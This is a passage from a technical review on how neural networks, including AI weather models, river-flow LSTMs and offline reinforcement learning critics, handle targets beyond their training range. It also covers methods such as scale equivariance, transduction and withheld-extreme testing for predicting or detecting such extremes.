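In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of missing targets by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. The air pressure at a cyclone's centre falls as the storm strengthens, so they removed every sample from the 1979 to 2015 data in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out a quarter of the samples, including nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained a second version on all the data, and a third on data with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times.

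They then tested the models on 20 cyclones of category 5, the strongest, from 2018 to 2023. In ERA5 these storms had pressures below 970 hPa. The two versions trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong cyclones, storms strengthened normally at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, this version predicted that it would weaken. All versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather and weaker cyclones.

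The outputs seem to have a soft cap just past the edge of the range, but only for tropical cyclones. The network had learned to output pressures below 988 hPa, because the remaining data still contained many of them from storms outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the physics of the two kinds of storm, which gives them different relations between pressure and wind.

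They also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. When tested on category 5 storms in that basin, these versions predicted strengthening in every case, and many forecasts went well below 970 hPa. These versions were still less accurate than the one trained on all the data. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched it on 3 of the 13 storms there.

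The basin experiment is a problem for the local version of the loss argument. When trained without strong Atlantic cyclones, the network still predicted very low pressures in the tropical Atlantic, even though doing so had never reduced its training loss. Whether the network can predict a value in a given place seems to depend on whether it has seen similar weather of that strength anywhere, rather than on whether it has seen that value there.

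### Rain in Dubai

A storm in April 2024 provided a natural test of the same idea. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in ERA5 data, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km by 100 km square around Dubai. The most in any 12 hours from 1979 to 2020, a period that covers the training data, was 33 mm.

Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm. Eight days ahead, GraphCast already forecast more than 40 mm. FuXi predicted the timing and location of the storm, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. The same local maximum therefore limited at most one model, FuXi, and FuXi's agreement with it could be a coincidence.

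The researchers distinguish two ways a model could get such a forecast right. It could extrapolate from weaker storms in the same place, or it could use what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data included many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north that brought at least as much rain. Winds as strong and air as humid had each occurred around Dubai before, but never in a combination that carried so much moisture north.

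Sun and colleagues found signs of translocation but none of extrapolation. They traced which parts of the input map influenced the rainfall forecast and trained the models further on altered data. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, because of the cost, so their explanation is less certain than the result for cyclones. They also found that the models did poorly on very heavy rain within the global range, so being in range is not enough when examples are rare.

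A record that exceeds every similar event in the world would be a harder test. Neither the Dubai case nor most of the local records of 2018 and 2020 provide that test. The closest test used a version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones, and the model largely failed.

### Newer models

Many newer AI weather models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with record values, because they learn from the same history. Two studies from October 2026 found that these models often do better than ECMWF's physical ensemble.

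Wessel and colleagues tested two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The difference was smaller when measured at 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% of records were above ECMWF's whole ensemble and 50–52% were above those of the AI models. The records were defined relative to 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so some of these temperatures were probably already within the local range of its training data.

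Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, ArchesWeatherGen, and U-Cast, which its developers released in 2026. Their main score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the record, and penalises both missed records and false alarms. All four models scored better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. For wind, three were 16–19% better and the small GenCast was 29% worse. At ten days ahead, the advantage for heat had shrunk to 2–10%.

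Better scores did not always mean better forecasts of records. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score for heat two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. The choice of reference also affected the results again. Against the HRES analysis, the other three models generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble for heat just beyond the record, though most did better further out.

Evidence on tropical cyclones also suggests that the gap has narrowed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three AI ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 cyclones. The two AI ensembles in operational use outperformed ECMWF's by more near cyclones than across the whole globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a database of cyclones and predicts their intensity better than specialised regional models. Neither result requires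 a model to go beyond its training range, because the training data included strong cyclones.

In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 journal papers in November and concluded that physical models still predict record values better than data-driven models. Almost all the record tests they found used models that predict an average, and they left out preprints, so the review does not contradict the newer results.

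The frequency of extreme-heat forecasts from the new models is the best evidence on the loss argument. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted temperatures that exceeded the local record by more than two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's maximum. In forecasts two days ahead, U-Cast and the small GenCast predicted such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, while WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen predicted it about two-thirds as often. Such heat occurred only 28 times, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the training data of U-Cast and GenCast contained no such temperatures for those places and months, and a cap at the local record would have made these forecasts too rare.

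## What should users do about outputs that stay in range?

A model whose outputs stay within the range of its training targets can be wrong even when every output looks plausible. The river-flow LSTMs that Baste and colleagues tested never predicted more than 60 mm per day, even for 1,000 mm of rain per day. Rivers do reach 60 mm per day, so a check that rejects impossible flows would accept this prediction. A network that extrapolated linearly might have predicted 2,000 mm per day, an error that someone would have noticed.

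### Errors on one side

When the correct answer is above the training range, a prediction within the range is always too low, so averaging over many cases does not cancel the errors. For example, if three floods reach 80, 100 and 150 mm per day and a model predicts 73 mm for each, the true average is 110 mm but the model's average is 73 mm.

Decisions that depend on a threshold can fail completely. If a warning goes out when the predicted flow passes 80 mm, a model that can't predict more than 73 mm can never trigger it. The limit also distorts comparisons between storms. The LSTMs' predictions barely rose between a 50-year storm and a 300-year storm, so a planner who trusted them would conclude that defences against the larger storm barely need to be higher.

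Ordinary accuracy scores give little warning of this, because extremes are rare. The same LSTMs did well on ordinary test data.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A common way to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and measure the spread of their answers. A shared output range limits that spread. If every answer lies between 1,000 and 3,000, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1,000, half the width of the range. For 10,000 + 10,000, every answer is then wrong by at least 17,000, yet the spread is zero if all the networks return 3,000.

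The uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. *Engression* (2023) defines it as the largest possible disagreement, at a distance δ outside the data, between two functions that agree on the data. If the functions can change by at most L per unit of input, this disagreement is 2Lδ, because one function could rise at rate L while the other falls at rate L. If we know only that the functions never decrease, the disagreement has no limit.

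Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, measured how the spread of an ensemble's predictions changes outside the training data. Their networks predicted the energy of carbon crystals from the positions of the atoms. The researchers built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: resampling the training data, changing the random starting weights, switching off random units, and saving versions from a single training run. Then they stretched and compressed the crystals well beyond the training data. In all four kinds of ensemble, the spread grew a little at first, more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. When they stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened instead of rising, and most of the correct values lay outside the uncertainty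 band.

The networks used tanh units, so saturation was an obvious possible cause. For strongly compressed graphene, the last layer's units were at the ends of their range and the spread was small. At a milder compression, the units were less saturated and the spread was larger. But the units were also saturated near graphene's normal spacing, where the networks had plenty of training data, so Kurniawan and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Saturation alone would also explain a spread that levels off better than one that shrinks, since each network can settle at a different value. SchNet, a network with a different design, was also overconfident outside the data, and its spread levelled off too in some cases.

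Networks can agree on a wrong answer even when nothing limits their outputs. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. The right rule, once recovered from the training data, determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant test questions. The ensembles answered those questions confidently but wrongly. Measures based on distance from the training data were too cautious and rated them the most uncertain.

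In *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), three networks predicted how a block would move as a simulated robot pushed it across a surface. When the researchers made the surface slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its former size, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its former level. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The cause was that the networks made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which is where the change in friction would show up. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more varied ensemble to help.

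Agreement between models is better evidence of accuracy inside the training conditions. With normal friction, the models' disagreement one step ahead had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual error. But a method's performance inside those conditions is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty on a simple curve and finds that methods that look equally successful within the data can give visibly different estimates outside it. Models with the same training history can also share a bias, as the AI weather models did on record winds.

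### When a limit helps

Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because estimates can grow without limit. Many methods train a network to estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation, called the action's Q-value. The training target is

r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a number slightly below 1. Part of each target comes from the network itself, so the target range can rise during training.

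This is most dangerous when the network learns from a fixed record of past actions. The highest Q-value often belongs to an action that nobody tried, so no real outcome corrects the estimate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest Q-values were almost always at the edge of the allowed range, because the ReLU networks had continued the trends in the data.

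A small example shows how the estimates can keep growing. Suppose the network estimates the Q-value as wx, with w = 1 and γ = 0.9. A recorded action has x = 1, and the highest-rated next action has x = 2. All rewards are 0, so the correct Q-value is 0. The network's estimate for the recorded action is 1, and the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises w by 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.08. The estimate is now 1.08, but the target has risen to 1.944. The gap has grown from 0.8 to 0.864, so the next step will be larger.

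Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this self-excitation. They use the neural tangent kernel to measure whether a training step raises the targets faster than the estimates. In one simplified network, they extrapolated a trend from steps 450 to 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when training failed.

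Layer normalisation weakens the link between recorded actions and distant ones. Yue and colleagues tested it on nine simulated movement tasks, using random samples of the usual data. With 1% of the data, it raised the total scores of two established methods, CQL from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC from 70 to 228. It made little difference with all the data. On a set of maze tasks, a method that averaged 29.6 without layer normalisation reached 80.8 with it, though the researchers also loosened the rule that kept the method close to the recorded actions.

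Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, add layer normalisation for the same reason. They derive a limit on the Q-value equal to the length of the output weight vector, although standard layer normalisation needs the factor of √d from the earlier derivation. Training can still raise this limit by enlarging the weights, but at any moment it applies to familiar and unfamiliar actions alike. In tasks with a simulated robot hand, they kept only the 22 human demonstrations out of 500 recorded attempts. Their method still beat earlier ones, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task. *WOMBET* (2026) still relies on this limit and also takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble.

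A limit on outputs is useful when a learner picks the action with the highest estimate, because such a learner tends to pick overestimates. In flood warning, underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

### Predicting a change or a ratio

Users can get predictions beyond the old range by choosing a target whose future values will stay within the range of its past values. Suppose a town's electricity use over four years is 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 units, a rise of 10% a year. A model can predict next year's use, the change from this year's use, or the ratio of next year's use to this year's. The table shows the forecasts for each target, assuming the model never exceeds its largest training target and each year's forecast is used to calculate the next.

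| Target | Largest in training | Forecast for next year | Forecast for ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 133.1 | 133.1 | 133.1 |
| Change | 12.1 | 145.2 | 254.1 |
| Ratio | 1.10 | 146.4 | 345.2 |

If growth stays at 10%, the ratio model is right. The change model predicts too little growth because the changes get larger each year. All three models have a ceiling, but the ratio model's ceiling is on the growth rate, so it still couldn't predict a year of 30% growth.

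Ratios become unstable when the current level is close to zero, and small errors compound. For example, predicting a yearly ratio of 1.11 instead of 1.10 makes the ten-year forecast about 9% too high. The current level can also be outside the range of the training inputs. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones received the current air pressure, yet it predicted that a record storm would weaken.

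Rescaling can also reduce precision. In the in-context regression experiments, dividing the values in each prompt by their own scale improved predictions for lines much steeper than those in training, but made predictions far less precise for lines similar to the training examples.

### Building in scale equivariance

A function is scale equivariant if multiplying its input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A designer can give any network this property. For addition, the designer divides both numbers by the larger one, has the network add the results, and multiplies its answer by the larger number. For 2000 + 2000, the network receives 1 and 1, just as it does for 1000 + 1000. It returns 2, and multiplying by 2000 gives 4000. This works even if the network's output has a hard bound, because that output never needs to exceed 2.

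A scale-equivariant model is suitable only if the real output scales in proportion to the input. A taxi fare of 3 plus 2 per kilometre does not. The fare for 10 km is 23, so a scale-equivariant model would predict 230 for 100 km instead of 203. Temperatures in degrees Celsius are also unsuitable, because their zero point is arbitrary.

Scaling also corrects only for the size of the inputs, not for the ratio between them. For 2000 + 100, the network receives 1 and 0.05, but in training the smaller number was always at least a third of the larger one. Rocha and colleagues describe a similar limit for a model with a built-in symmetry, which worked at angles absent from its training data but failed at new distances from the centre.

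The transformer whose last step was ridge regression showed the clearest measured gain, with an error on steep lines more than 300 times smaller than the ordinary transformer's. In hydrology, the 2026 river model HydEquivNet connects scale equivariance with the unit hydrograph, a classical method in which twice as much runoff from the same pattern of rain produces twice the flow. A model that made flow proportional to rainfall instead of runoff would tend to underestimate the largest floods, because saturated ground sheds a larger share of the rain.

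### Predicting from differences

Another method predicts a new case from a known case, called the anchor, and the difference between the two. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call this bilinear transduction in *Learning to Extrapolate*. One network turns the difference into a list of numbers, f, another turns the anchor into a list, g, and the prediction is the dot product f·g.

In the 2000 + 2000 example, with 1500 + 1500 as the anchor, each number has to rise by 500. The same difference occurred in training, between 500 + 500 and 1000 + 1000. If g is (3000, 1) and f is (1, 1000), the prediction is 3000 × 1 + 1 × 1000 = 4000. The anchor also occurred in training, so only its combination with this difference is new.

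The method needs a useful way to subtract one case from another, and an answer that splits into a small number of such products. It also works only within a limited distance of the training data. No two numbers in the addition data differ by more than 1000, so the method can extend from an anchor only as far as 2500 + 2500. Netanyahu and colleagues saw the same limit in their experiments, where predictions were accurate up to a distance beyond the training range about equal to the range's width.

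The method did well on repeating functions but poorly on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success to the symmetry of repeating functions, which provides the simple structure the method needs. But polynomials also have this structure. For example, with an anchor x and a difference d, (x + d)² = x²·1 + 2x·d + 1·d², a sum of three products. The networks may have failed to learn this structure.

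When a simulated robot arm had to push an object in directions that training had not covered, its average miss was 0.258 with an ordinary network and 0.02 with transduction. When the arm only had to reach a point, a linear model did just as well as transduction. The goals in these tests were unfamiliar, but the movements may have been no larger than those in training.

### Searching for record materials

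Segal and colleagues used transduction to predict values outside the training range. People who search for new materials often want one that is stiffer or more heat-resistant than any known, so a model that never predicts values above those in its training data is of little use to them. The researchers trained only on pairs in which the anchor had the lower value, so the model learned to predict higher values from lower ones. For example, to predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, it started from BiHoPd, because the difference between those two materials resembled the difference between BiDyPd and B₄ReTh, which were both in the training set.

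The table compares transduction with the best of three other models on materials and molecules with values in the top 5%, which the researchers had withheld. "Records found" is the share of these materials and molecules that a model identified as out of range.

| Property | Error, best other model | Error, transduction | Records found, best other model | Records found, transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
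| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 31% | 50% |
| Shear modulus (GPa) | 65.3 | 63.2 | 0.3% | 8% |
| Band gap (eV) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 3% | 13% |
| Yield strength (MPa) | 731 | 591 | 0% | 0% |
| Hydration energy of molecules | 0.42 | 0.08 | 6% | 78% |

Transduction had the lowest error on 14 of the 16 tasks, but it found more than 30% of the records on only four. These percentages may not be based on a strict cut-off, because the paper reports that ridge regression found 18% of the records for the Debye temperature, a property related to stiffness, even though its plotted predictions for that property never exceeded the training range.

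A model can rank materials well enough to find good candidates even if it underestimates all the best ones and predicts no values above the range. On yield strength, transduction identified no records, but it scored 0.67 out of 1 for picking out the strongest steels, while the other three models scored 0. This dataset was small, though, with only 312 steels.

Within the training range, transduction was less accurate than CrabNet, an established neural network, on all 12 properties of solids. For the bulk modulus in the table, CrabNet's error was 10.2 GPa, compared with 19.4 GPa for transduction. Using each model where it is more accurate would require knowing in advance which materials have values outside that range.

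A related method trains a model on many small extrapolation problems so that it learns to extrapolate. *Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn* (2024) reports an R² of 0.49 for this method on one group of crystals and 0.61 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.55 for a model with an ordinary linear last step. The groups differed in chemical composition, so these results are evidence about unfamiliar inputs more than about target values beyond the training range.

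### Adding simulated extremes

If the training data contain no extreme cases, a physical simulator can supply some. This widens the target range, so the network no longer has to predict values outside it. The method assumes the simulator is accurate in conditions that nobody has measured. If it underestimates runoff from saturated ground, the network will learn the same mistake, and testing on more floods from the same simulator will not reveal it.

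The cyclone experiments suggest that adding extreme events to the training data could help, although the experiments used reconstructed weather rather than simulated storms. FourCastNet forecast much stronger storms when its training data included strong cyclones from other ocean basins than when it included no strong cyclones. Simulated extremes may therefore help even if they occur in a different place from the next record-breaking event.

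Adding a few extreme examples to the training data may not be enough. The Swiss river data already contained floods above the LSTMs' limit, but training did not raise the limit to include them. Adding many more extremes, or giving them more weight, can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases, as happened when transformers were trained on a wider range of numbers. The hybrid river models avoid some of these problems by including the physical equations in the model.

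### Testing a model before relying on it

The most direct test is to sort the examples by target, withhold the top 5% to 20%, train on the rest and predict the withheld cases. A useful baseline predicts the largest remaining target for every withheld case. If the model does no better, its high predictions add nothing to that baseline. Also withholding a band from the middle of the range shows whether the model struggles with any targets missing from training or only with those beyond the training range.

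Similar cases in the training data can make the test too easy. A model tested on Atlantic cyclones may have learned from equally strong ones in the Pacific. The tester has to withhold comparable events from every region to learn how the model would handle an event with no precedent.

The next step is to plot the predictions against the true values. Points that flatten into a horizontal line suggest a limit, points that turn back towards the average suggest a default answer, and a slope that stays below 1 suggests a soft cap. Noise can also lower the slope, because cases chosen for their extreme outcomes include many that no forecast could have predicted. Grouping cases by prediction avoids this problem. If the true values average 3,400 when the model predicts about 3,000, the model does underestimate high values.

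When no extreme cases exist, testers can take a real input and increase one part of it step by step, as Baste and colleagues did with rainfall. They don't need to know the correct outputs to see where the network's output levels off, and an expert can judge whether that is plausible.

Once the model is in use, comparing its predictions with what happens is a better way to detect failures than checking whether the members of an ensemble agree. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery surface, the gap between each prediction and the next observation roughly doubled while disagreement within the ensemble fell. This warning comes only after the first errors, so it is more useful for a robot that can stop and replan than for a forecast of a single flood. Checking for inputs outside the training range gives an earlier warning, but it misses inputs within that range whose correct answers fall outside the range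 of the training targets. Such inputs were common in the TabularMath tables.

Users can also test some networks without data. Anyone with the weights can calculate the hard bound on the outputs and convert it to the original units if the last hidden layer uses tanh or sigmoid units, the model is an LSTM with a linear output layer, or a final normalisation comes just before the output. If the bound is below the highest value that matters, such as the level of a flood defence, the model is unsuitable for that purpose. A higher bound does not show that the model is suitable, because outputs can level off well below it, as they did in the Swiss LSTMs.
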